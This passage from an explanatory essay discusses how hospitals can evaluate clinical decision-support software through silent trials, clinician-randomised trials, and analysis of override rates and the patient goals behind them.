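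The answers also describe what patients believed about their care, which may differ from the care itself. Some patients may have received comfort-focused care without realising it. Checking medical records would not fully solve this, because the same drug can both relieve symptoms and extend life, and reviewers often disagree about what a treatment was for.

### Silent trials and overrides

Before software affects anyone's care, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations for current patients that neither the patients nor their clinicians see. The hospital learns whether the software works with live data and how often it disagrees with doctors. If researchers also ask these patients about their goals, they can check whether the software recommends aggressive treatment for people who put comfort first. A silent trial cannot show whether the advice would change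 anyone's mind, because nobody receives it.

Measuring that requires a trial in which some clinicians have the software and others do not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial that randomised 103 clinicians and analysed 9,347 patient visits. Randomising clinicians instead of patients makes sense for this kind of software, because what a doctor learns from it while treating one patient can affect how they treat the next.

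Dullabh and colleagues recommend reassessing the software periodically once it is in regular use. Hospitals can track overrides, cases in which a clinician rejects a recommendation, but the override rate is difficult to interpret. If doctors override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, the other 950 may have been good advice, or the doctors may have been too busy to question them, like the physicians who sent faulty AI-written messages unedited. A high rate could mean that the software is poor or that doctors are adapting reasonable suggestions to individual patients.

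The reasons for overrides are more informative than the rate. If 30 of the 50 overrides happened because the patient wanted something else, and most of those patients wanted less aggressive treatment, the developer should probably change the default or have the software ask about goals first. But these records include only patients who spoke up or whose doctor asked. The hospital should also contact a random sample of the other 950 and ask what mattered to them, whether anyone had asked them this before recommending a treatment, and whether they would choose the same treatment again.
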